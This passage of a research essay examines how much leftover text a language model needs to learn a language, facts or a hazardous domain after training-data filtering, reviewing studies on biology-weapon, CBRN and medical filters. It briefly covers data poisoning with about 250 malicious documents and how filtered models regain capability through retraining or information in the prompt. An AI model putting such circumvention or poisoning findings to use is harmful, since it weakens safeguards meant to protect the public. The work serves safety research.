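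Adding 50 million words of a second language barely changed the models' English scores. Models this small apparently transferred little between the languages, at least into English.

*Copy First, Translate Later* trained a multilingual model on text that was half English, with 6.25% from each of eight other languages. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 185 million tokens and tested each copy. After 9.5 billion tokens in total, or about 590 million in each of the eight languages, the model chose the correct sentence more than 90% of the time on tests of subject–verb agreement in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

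At that stage the model could barely translate a word. It mostly copied a word from the prompt, which works for pairs such as Spanish "ala" and Italian "ala", both meaning "wing". Copying part of a word could also cause errors. For example, it translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable", which starts with the same three letters but has a different meaning. It first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations after about 11 billion tokens of training, or 690 million per language. By the end of training, at about 2.3 billion tokens per language, it translated 32.1% of words correctly on average.

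These thresholds may be higher than a filtered English model would need. The model in this experiment was still learning all nine languages, including English, when it reached the thresholds. Arnett and colleagues' result suggests that a model already trained on trillions of tokens of English might need less text in a new language.

The best evidence on how much text a model needs to perform comparably to good multilingual models involves billions of tokens per language. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports training models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. About 80 billion of each model's tokens were in 13 languages other than English, or roughly 6 billion per language. On translated tests of academic knowledge, school science and reading comprehension, the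 models were competitive with openly available models trained with 4 to 10 times as much computation.

The company has a commercial interest in showing that models learn more from well-chosen text, but its controlled experiments support that claim. It trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in another language. Selecting and rewriting the text in both languages, with methods designed for each, raised scores by an average of 16.9% compared with a random sample of the same size. So six billion tokens of ordinary web text might have achieved less.

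Nobody in these studies looked for the smallest amount of text that produces fluency. DatologyAI's 6 billion tokens per language were enough, but fewer might have been too. The evidence so far suggests that a model shows detectable traces of a language after around 1 million tokens, and needs up to several hundred million for reliable grammar and up to several billion for strong exam performance. The 10 million tokens left in the example of a 99% filter on a 10-trillion-token corpus would be well above the first figure and far below the other two.

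The table below orders these results by dose, along with the earlier results for GPT-2 and for Qorib and colleagues' model. They can't be read as a single exposure curve because the studies used different languages, tests and model sizes.

| Study | Dose of the language | Model size (parameters) | Level of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnett and colleagues | 0.98 million tokens of English, after Dutch | 124 million | Trace: Dutch sentence structure influences English |
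| Radford and colleagues (GPT-2) | About 3 million tokens of French | 1.5 billion | Partial skill: 5 BLEU into French, 11.5 into English |
| Shilov and colleagues | 7.2 million tokens of Spanish | 64 million | Trace: lower loss than with no Spanish |
| Zeng and colleagues | 50 million words (about 67 million tokens), repeated 20 times | 124 million | Close to parity with a small single-language model on grammar |
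| Qorib and colleagues | Over 200 million tokens of Chinese, over 300 million of Indonesian | 1.1 billion | Almost no translation: below 3 BLEU |
| *Copy First, Translate Later* | About 590 million tokens per language | 1.7 billion | Partial skill: over 90% on subject–verb agreement |
| *Copy First, Translate Later* | About 690 million tokens per language | 1.7 billion | Partial skill: first translations of words with no shared tokens |
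| *Copy First, Translate Later* | About 2.3 billion tokens per language | 1.7 billion | Partial skill: 32.1% of single words translated correctly |
| *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* | About 6 billion selected tokens per language | 3 billion and 8 billion | Competitive with open multilingual models on exam questions |
| Shao and colleagues | About 60 billion tokens, without bilingual documents | 1.35 billion | Normal reasoning scores, but translation at less than half the usual BLEU |

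## Why facts may need more exposure than a language

A model may need larger doses than those in the table above to learn other subjects, because a language is unusually redundant, with the same grammar in nearly every sentence. Much hazardous knowledge instead consists of particular facts and procedures, each of which may appear in only a few documents.

Suppose the 10 million tokens left over in the earlier example come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. The model then trains on that fact ten times. Ten million tokens of French, at 20 tokens per sentence, would contain 500,000 sentences that follow much the same grammar.

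Even within one language, models learn common grammatical patterns from far less text than they need for knowledge of the world. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words of English. About 10 million words gave 90% of the improvement on tests of syntax. Models learned agreement, which occurs several times in many sentences, almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Rarer patterns, such as those in complex questions, took up to 100 million. Scores on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, though these scores were noisy.

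Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, found a similar gap in a model they trained on 92 million words of French, repeated several times. The model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs on a test of Quebec French grammar but scored no better than chance on a test of world knowledge. The knowledge score is limited evidence because the test was designed for English models, and the researchers expected a French model to do badly on the English tests.

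### A share below which models memorised almost nothing

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues' *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the details were random, a model could learn them only by memorising them. Software turned each detail into a sentence using one of five templates and shuffled the sentences every time, so no biography was repeated word for word.

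The researchers mixed these biographies with ordinary web pages and trained models on the mixture. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted an answer correct only if it matched exactly. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 different biographies. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

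| Biographies as a share of training text | Details answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

With a 410-million-parameter model and four times as many biographies, the score rose even more abruptly. It was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%.

More training did not rescue the models below the threshold. The number of times a model trains on each biography is:

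exposures = training tokens × share of biographies ÷ tokens in one copy of the biographies

The 320,000 biographies come to about 32 million tokens. The 70-million-parameter model that trained on a 45% share therefore met each one about 450 times:

32 billion × 0.45 ÷ 32 million = 450

Gu and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on 512 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in training, but the model still scored near zero. It was trained on around 100 billion tokens of biographies, seven times as many as the model that answered 58% of the questions.

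The smaller model was also large enough to hold the information. The random details in one biography amount to about 46 bits, so those in all 320,000 come to roughly 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would let this one store 140 million bits.

### Why the change is so abrupt

Gu and colleagues' explanation is that biographies compete with web text for the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the total loss, so each unit of capacity is best used to learn whatever reduces that loss most. They compare the problem to packing a knapsack with the items worth the most for their size.

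Let *r* be the biographies' share of the training text and *p* the frequency of any one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies reduces the total loss by:

r × p

The web text has common patterns, which are very valuable to learn, and a long tail of rare ones. Loss on such text usually falls as a power of model size, so the benefit of one more bit shrinks as capacity (*M*) grows:

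(1 − r) × A × α ÷ M^(α + 1)

*A* and *α* are constants that describe how quickly web loss falls. While the second quantity is larger, an ideal model would use all its capacity for web text and learn no biographies. In a larger model, the web patterns still to be learned are rarer, and at some point the biographies become more valuable to learn. Every fact in the biographies is equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same model size.

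Setting the two quantities equal gives the critical share. When *r* is small, it is approximately:

critical share ∝ 1 ÷ (p × M^(α + 1))

A single fact's frequency in the whole training text is *r* × *p*, so each fact has a threshold frequency proportional to 1 ÷ M^(α + 1).

To test this prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some appearing in the training data much more often than others, and trained models of several sizes. For each model, they found the most common group on which it scored below 80%. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the web loss. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare. They found a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views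 as a proxy for how common facts are in training text.

The threshold applies to individual facts, so shares of 30% or 40% are relevant to filtering even though leftover text is a minute fraction of a corpus. When 320,000 biographies make up 30% of the text, each one is about a millionth of it. A smaller collection would need a smaller total share.

Gu and colleagues showed this by removing biographies from the training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned essentially nothing from 1.28 million biographies that made up 20% of its training text. When the researchers kept only 720,000 biographies and repeated them more often to maintain the 20% share, the model answered 40% of questions about the remaining people, compared with 1% when they kept 800,000.

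Stating facts in a short form also helped. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added entries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share at 10%. Entries amounting to a tenth of the original biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of facts learned, and three times as many entries raised it about twentyfold.

As with translation, the number of leftover tokens is a poor guide to what a model will learn. A model is much more likely to learn what is on a page if the filter misses a hundred copies of that page than if it misses a hundred unrelated pages. A terse table may also teach more facts than an article of the same length.

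Real subjects will probably not show such a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues point out that facts in ordinary text differ in difficulty and frequency, so a model would reach the threshold for each fact at a different point. Their largest models showed the same pattern, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on only 2 billion tokens and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 1 billion.

### Facts in ordinary text

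Studies of real facts find that models answer much more accurately about facts that appear often in the training text, but that accuracy rises gradually with frequency. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the training sentences that mentioned both its subject and the answer, such as a country and its capital. Their best model answered 33% of questions correctly when there were fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 85% when there were more.

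They fitted a curve to the chance of a correct answer:

chance = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^a

Here *x* is the number of encounters, and *a* measures how efficiently a model learns. For the best model, *a* was 0.12, which gives a 34% chance after 10 encounters and 49% after 100. The curve is too low for common facts, giving only 62% after 1,000 encounters. It also can't show whether individual facts have thresholds, because Christoph and colleagues chose a smooth function to describe groups of facts.

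With no encounters, the curve still gives a 12% chance. Some of this may come from lucky guesses or from mentions left out of the count, such as a sentence that uses a pronoun instead of a name. Christoph and colleagues also suggest that models make educated guesses from related facts.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) counted mentions more carefully, using software that links names, nicknames and pronouns to the right person or thing. Its models were also trained on Wikipedia, but they had to produce the answer instead of choosing it. They correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, because most concerned rare facts. The number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer predicted success better than the popularity of either one.

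The two studies differ on which facts larger models learn better. Christoph and colleagues' larger models improved mainly on rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues' models, with up to 1 billion parameters, improved on facts found in at least 100 passages and hardly at all on rarer ones. The difference may come partly from the tests, since a model that has learned a fact weakly can sometimes pick the right option but not produce the answer. Frequency did not fully determine what a model retained. Gottesman and colleagues' largest model learned some facts that appeared fewer than ten times in its training data and forgot some that appeared over 1,000 times.

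Loss may overstate how many facts a model can use. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on documents containing updated facts. Frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned a fact, and the models learned little or nothing about rare subjects. When a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the documents 100 times, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off, but its ability to answer questions about the facts peaked after three to five repetitions and then collapsed.

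### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined the effects of frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software checked each reference against scholarly databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

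The scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises and levels off near 1:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

*P* is the number of parameters, in billions, and *S* is the number of publications on the topic. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout.

Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and adding topic frequency raised that to 60%. Smaller models also tended to recall only famous papers. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

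Smith and colleagues also propose a threshold. They suggest that a model stores many facts in overlapping form, so each fact must be strong enough to stand out from the interference of the others. Repetition strengthens a fact, and a larger model has less interference. Because a topic contains both common and rare facts, the average score can rise smoothly even if each fact has a sharp threshold. This would reconcile their gradual curve with Gu and colleagues' sudden jump.

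The formula can't yet be applied to leftover text. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they counted publications instead. This is a rough substitute because a new paper on a topic often adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. They also did not vary frequency themselves, so they can't establish that it caused the differences, and they tested only references, and only in English. One author co-founded the company that makes the checking software, but the other authors ran the comparison with human reviewers, which found 94% agreement and no case in which the software accepted an invented reference.

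### General understanding may be as redundant as grammar

The redundancy objection is much weaker for general understanding of a field. Most virology papers rely on the same ideas about how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, just as most French sentences rely on the same grammar. A model might learn these ideas from scattered leftover text, even if it learned few of the specific facts. It could then follow a technical paper or explain a mechanism, even if it couldn't recall an exact figure.

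Gu and colleagues found support for this reply in experiments with simple procedures. They wrote examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers and added 3 million tokens of them to a collection of web pages about mathematics. When this collection made up half the training text, the examples made up less than 0.01%. A model with 70 million parameters still solved 60% of new problems after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. A model of the same size answered a similar share of questions about biographies only when they made up almost half its training text. The examples all show the same procedure, but each biography contains facts found nowhere else.

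Learning to find the largest number also had a threshold, though the task is far simpler than laboratory work. The models failed to learn it if its examples made up too small a share of the training text, or if the models were too small.

A task that depends on facts as well as a procedure can need more exposure. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters to say which of two countries is larger. They used 1.1 billion tokens of training text and varied the share that stated such comparisons. When the share was 0.01%, or about 110,000 tokens, the models never learned the task and ended up favouring a country based on its position in the question. They learned the task when the share was 0.1%, or about 1.1 million tokens.

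Chan and colleagues call this a critical density. But the total amount of text was fixed, so the share and the number of tokens always rose together, and either could have been the cause.

### A count or a share

A model might learn a fact after training on it a certain number of times, however much other text there is (a count threshold), or only if the fact makes up a certain share of the training text (a ratio threshold). Gu and colleagues' results on biographies clearly support a ratio threshold, since about 450 exposures were enough at a higher share and 3,000 were not enough at a lower one.

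*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that share also matters in more realistic text. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each item up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test. Forgetting may be part of the reason, because copies are further apart in a larger corpus. Smaller models trained on the inserted text only during the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end.

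Wei and colleagues found no sharp threshold, however. In the smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question improved scores on three of the test sets, so a low share weakened memorisation but did not rule it out.

Other evidence seems to favour a threshold based on the number of copies rather than their share of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents had a similar effect on models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But the larger models were also the ones with larger corpora. Under Gu and colleagues' law, the threshold share falls slightly faster than model size grows. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of copies needed stays almost constant, so a threshold that is really a share could look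 like a fixed number.

Whether the threshold is a count or a ratio matters when a developer enlarges a corpus without changing its composition, the filter or the size of the model. The amount of leftover text grows with the corpus, so under a count threshold, a filter that was good enough for the old corpus may fail on the new one. Training on the same text twice has a similar effect. Under a ratio threshold, the filter remains good enough because the leftover text is still the same share of the total, and adding harmless text would provide some protection by diluting what the filter missed.

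A larger model could remove that protection by lowering the threshold share. The recall a filter needs therefore depends heavily on which of the two thresholds is used, and a later section calculates the difference. With either threshold, whether a model learns a specific fact depends on how often that fact survives the filter, and the total for the whole domain can hide a few pages that survive in many copies.

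## Experiments with imperfect filters on medicine and hazardous biology

If a fact has to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, a filter might miss a few percent of the text on a subject and still stop the model from learning most of the facts. Three teams have tested imperfect filters on scientific subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology relevant to weapons, Chen and colleagues filtered out text on CBRN weapons, and Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine. None of them counted the target-domain tokens that got through, so their results can't be plotted directly on an exposure curve, though a very rough count is possible for the weapons-related biology.

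### A word list that caught 98%

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a much larger share of academic papers, Wikipedia articles and question-answering exercises. They filtered each stage with either the word list alone or the word list followed by the classifier.

The classifier returned about half of the flagged documents to the corpus. In the last stage, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The published precision and recall figures cover only the word list, so it is unclear how many hazardous documents the classifier returned.

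The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Because a model can guess many of the answers, they dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran the version described earlier, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

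| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice, guessable questions dropped | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
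| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the models rated each answer separately, every filtered model scored within two points of chance. When they saw all the options together, their margin over chance was between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's. They may have used clues in the options that the three other models had missed, or they may have known enough to recognise some right answers. Unfamiliarity with exam questions doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because when the researchers trained one of each on about 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points.

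The filters did little harm to other abilities. On general tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading, no average fell by more than about half a point. O'Brien and colleagues also describe the effect on general capabilities as minor, including on high-school and college biology.

How much hazardous text did these models train on anyway? The first-stage corpus had about 410 million documents, averaging roughly 1,220 tokens. The team also built a looser filter, which removed a document only if the classifier scored part of it above 0.5, and this took out 0.94% of the corpus. If that is about the true share of hazardous documents, and the word list missed 2% of them, then the first stage contained:

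410 million × 0.0094 × 0.02 × 1,220 ≈ 94 million residual tokens

If only one document in 10,000 was hazardous, the figure would be 1 million. Both figures could be too low, because the word list may miss more among ordinary web pages than it did among the labelled documents.

Even the lower figure is a third of the amount of French text that GPT-2 trained on, and the higher one is about 30 times as much. Yet the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject when they couldn't compare answer options. This fits the view that models need more exposure to learn facts than to learn a language. The kind of text the filter missed may also have limited what the models learned, since a document with fewer than two of the listed technical terms is unlikely to explain much advanced virology.

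O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with the looser filter but left them out of their main tests. The models' scores on those tests would show how much competence returns when the same kind of model trains on more leftover text.

### A 33% reduction that was 2.9 points

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced accuracy on hazardous questions "by 33% relative", which is easy to misread as a third of the score. The percentage refers to the margin over guessing, which earns 25%:

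(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be noticeably more or less than a third. On the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 46% of the margin on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. The two results are closer than they first appear, but they are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned much less.

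Besides the methods described earlier, the team in this study tried comparing how well two models, one of them specialised in hazardous text, predicted a document. The large model with written instructions and the smaller classifier both did very well in testing, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94. If the smaller classifier had equal precision and recall, it missed about 6% of the hazardous test documents.

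But the machine-written test documents did not represent the real corpus well. The hazardous ones were answers to questions from WMDP, the benchmark the team later used to test the filtered models. The researchers also read samples of what the classifier flagged in the real corpus and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This checked the classifier's precision but couldn't show what it had missed.

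The choice of threshold may explain part of the smaller effect. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, compared with 0.0105 for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. If the two scales are comparable, Chen and colleagues removed only documents that their classifier rated as almost certainly in the target domain, which would protect harmless text but leave more of the target domain in the training data. At this threshold, they found no significant decline in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

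### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web pages selected for educational value, because even their largest model did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages.

To label individual tokens for filtering, they took about 600 internal features of an existing language model that respond to medical content and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" would count. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute and reads the text on both sides of a token. It had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages and disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. A second classifier, for whole documents, had an F1 score of 0.941.

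Token filtering worked well even with an 11% error rate. The largest filtered models scored around chance on medical entrance questions from India and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no substantial loss in other subjects. The effect was even larger when they answered health questions in their own words, where token filtering made correct answers 10 or 20 times rarer (the paper gives both figures). One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering made the answers worse by much less, even though its classifier had the higher F1 score. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size.

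The researchers trained a simple classifier on a filtered model's internal state. It could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as a classifier trained on the unfiltered model's internal state, but it had much more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had therefore learned to separate medical text from other text without learning much about medicine.

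One filtered model could still recognize health questions well enough to learn to decline them. After the researchers trained the models to decline such questions, the model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder did so about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely declined ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents declined health questions and ordinary requests at similar rates.

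### Why the first errors do the most damage

Rathi and Radford also made their filter worse on purpose. They took the labels from their best classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens stayed in training and some harmless ones dropped out. With a share *r* of the labels flipped, the error rate is:

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − *r*) + 0.89 × *r*

The first term covers tokens that the classifier mislabeled and the researchers did not flip. The second covers tokens that the classifier labeled correctly and the researchers flipped.

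For each error rate, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters and measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. A smaller amount means the filter had a larger effect. As the error rate rose from its lowest level, the filter's effect shrank quickly at first and then more and more slowly, following a power law in which each doubling of the error rate weakens the filter by about the same factor.

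The likely reason is that the effect depends on the proportional increase in leftover text. Suppose the classifier misses medical tokens at the same rate as it makes errors overall. Flipping 5% of its labels raises the share it misses from 11% to 14.9%, so the model trains on 35% more medical text. Increasing the flipped labels from 40% to 45% raises the missed share from 42.2% to 46.1%, which is only 9% more text. The same reasoning explains why a small decline in quality does the most harm to a filter that is already good.

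The experiment can't confirm this for a filter as good as O'Brien and colleagues' word list, because the lowest error rate in the experiment was 11%. The experiment also flipped labels at random, which lets through some text on every medical topic. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as slang or unusual page formats, so it could leave one topic almost intact and remove another completely at the same overall error rate.

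### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold can make up for a mediocre classifier. In a hypothetical corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 1% come from the target domain. At a high threshold, the filter catches 90% of the domain text and removes 1% of everything else, which leaves 1 billion domain tokens. At a much lower threshold, it catches 99% of the domain text and removes 20% of everything else, which leaves 100 million domain tokens.

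The tradeoff is worthwhile because a large enough model can learn ordinary subjects from the four-fifths of their text that remains, but may not learn the target domain from the remaining hundredth of its text.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training models on text filtered at a range of thresholds. In large enough models, lower thresholds gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, though they made every model somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters, but they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so they are extrapolating to bad ones.

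O'Brien and colleagues' results support the same approach, since their word list removed many harmless documents with little effect on general test scores. They write that this moved them towards thinking that filters more often remove too little than too much. However, their models were much less capable than frontier models, and a model that correctly answers only 45% of general academic questions may learn little specialised biology even without filtering.

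Better classifiers would reduce the drawbacks of filtering, and they may not need better labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels that covered whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. They also used a weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier was better than the weak one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents.

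### Parity takes far more text than a partial skill

Another way to estimate how much text a model needs to learn a subject is to filter that subject out of its training data, then train the finished model on it and see how much text it takes to catch up with an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of expert-selected papers, counting two passes through the collection. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one, even though the test questions came from the same body of papers.

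In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with biology articles from Wikipedia, about 85 to 92 million tokens of later training restored the domain. Their models were much smaller, and they measured loss, which is easier to restore than the ability to answer questions. *DETER*, the study of medical text described earlier, reported a match in loss after only 0.10 million tokens. The largest of the three totals is about 3,000 times the smallest, so a relearning figure means little without knowing which test was used.

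The kind of filter also matters. Rathi and Radford compared their largest filtered models with one from which they had tried to erase medicine after training. To match the unfiltered model's medical loss, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the erased model, and the model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many.

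A model trained on filtered data needs a lot of text to match an unfiltered model because some of the content in any field appears far more often than the rest. The vocabulary and central ideas turn up on almost every page, so the model learns them early. After that, it lags behind the unfiltered model mostly on rare material, and it must see each rare fact repeatedly to learn it. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in text halves the remaining gap. A model that closes half the gap with 1 million tokens would need 10 million to close three-quarters of it and 1 billion to close 94%.

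The unfiltered model had also trained on far more text from the domain. If 0.94% of O'Brien and colleagues' first-stage corpus was hazardous, the model trained on about 4.7 billion tokens of such text in that stage, more than 15 times what the filtered models received later.

Relearning totals probably understate how much leftover text a model would need for the same result. The text in these experiments is concentrated and comes at the end of training, when the model already knows English and general science and has no time to forget what it learns. Leftover text is also usually of lower quality than papers chosen by experts.

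Some of the improvement may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite hazardous papers so that the advanced biology in them was false, and mixed the results into training. They hoped this would make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that reads like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Leftover text with no correct hazardous facts could have a similar effect, and a developer who relied on such questions would think the filter had failed.

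When the team continued training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject, the models' scores did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when it processes hazardous biology. These results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject rather than failing to use it.

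### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers from the hazardous area and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

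This supports the idea that general understanding survives filtering more easily than specific facts do, because the models could follow a technical abstract on a subject that the filter had almost removed. The support is modest, since the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading the abstract. Applying a procedure from a long paper to a new problem would be a much harder test.

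Circuit breaking made filtered models fail these questions even when they were given the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. No combination still worked after the researchers had also trained the models on hazardous papers. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and argues that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. Developers have also filtered the training data of DNA and protein models, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss the shortcomings of this approach in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

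### Did the laboratories get worse results?

Chen and colleagues presented their experiment as a success in August 2025. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later wrote less favourably about filtering in a post on X. Wei said the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. Going further would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Wei gave no scores in the post and did not describe the filters.

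A member of O'Brien and colleagues' team replied, in a personal capacity, that such accounts are useful but leave out details readers need to judge them. These include how much knowledge of ordinary biology was lost for a given reduction in hazardous knowledge, and whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the damage in the team's own work. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. To get around the loss of usefulness, the team member suggested that a developer could give most users a filtered model, then train a copy of it on the removed text for registered scientists.

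The published results conflict less than the argument suggests. A fall of 2.9 points is relatively small, so Jerry Wei's description of narrow filtering fits what Chen and colleagues had reported. O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect from a much broader filter, which removed one document in twelve. People still disagree about how much capability a frontier model would lose to a filter that broad. The tests on 6.9-billion-parameter models can't settle this, because those models were never good enough at biology to help a working scientist.

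Anthropic's later research doesn't settle it either. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because a company that wants one version with virology and one without would have to pay to train two models. It describes an alternative, developed with the research company AE Studio, that is another form of the removable parameters described earlier. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the removable ones worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse. Anthropic measured only how well the models predicted text, and it warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate.

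The companies could produce better evidence. Stella Biderman told Fortune that they have the resources for studies like the one by O'Brien and colleagues, and she attributed their secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright claims.

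## What a model can infer from related subjects

A filter with perfect recall would leave no residual text, but the model would still train on text about related subjects. For example, a model trained on nothing about dangerous viruses could still learn about harmless viruses, how cells work and laboratory methods. This knowledge may give it some competence in the target domain, an effect called transfer, which better recall can't prevent.

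A model may need less text to learn a filtered subject if it already knows one that shares structure with it, such as grammar or chemistry. A better filter still helps in this case, because the model mainly learns the subject from leftover text. A model may also combine hints from many documents to work out a fact that none of them states, which could happen even if the filter removed every document about the subject.

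### Help from other languages, counted in tokens

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured shared structure by converting it into an amount of text. They first trained 1,989 small models on one language each, using between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, and fitted an exposure curve for each of 252 languages. They then trained 8,454 models on a target language mixed with text from ten others. For each mixed model, they used the curve to find how many tokens of the target language alone would have given the same performance:

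gain = equivalent tokens ÷ actual tokens − 1

With 1 million tokens of the target language, adding the ten most similar languages helped as much on average, in the best case, as increasing the target-language text to 1.33 million tokens, a gain of 33%. Adding the ten least similar languages gave a gain of 22%. Both figures are for the largest models in the study, with about 45 million parameters. The smallest models, with about 9 million, gained only 12%.

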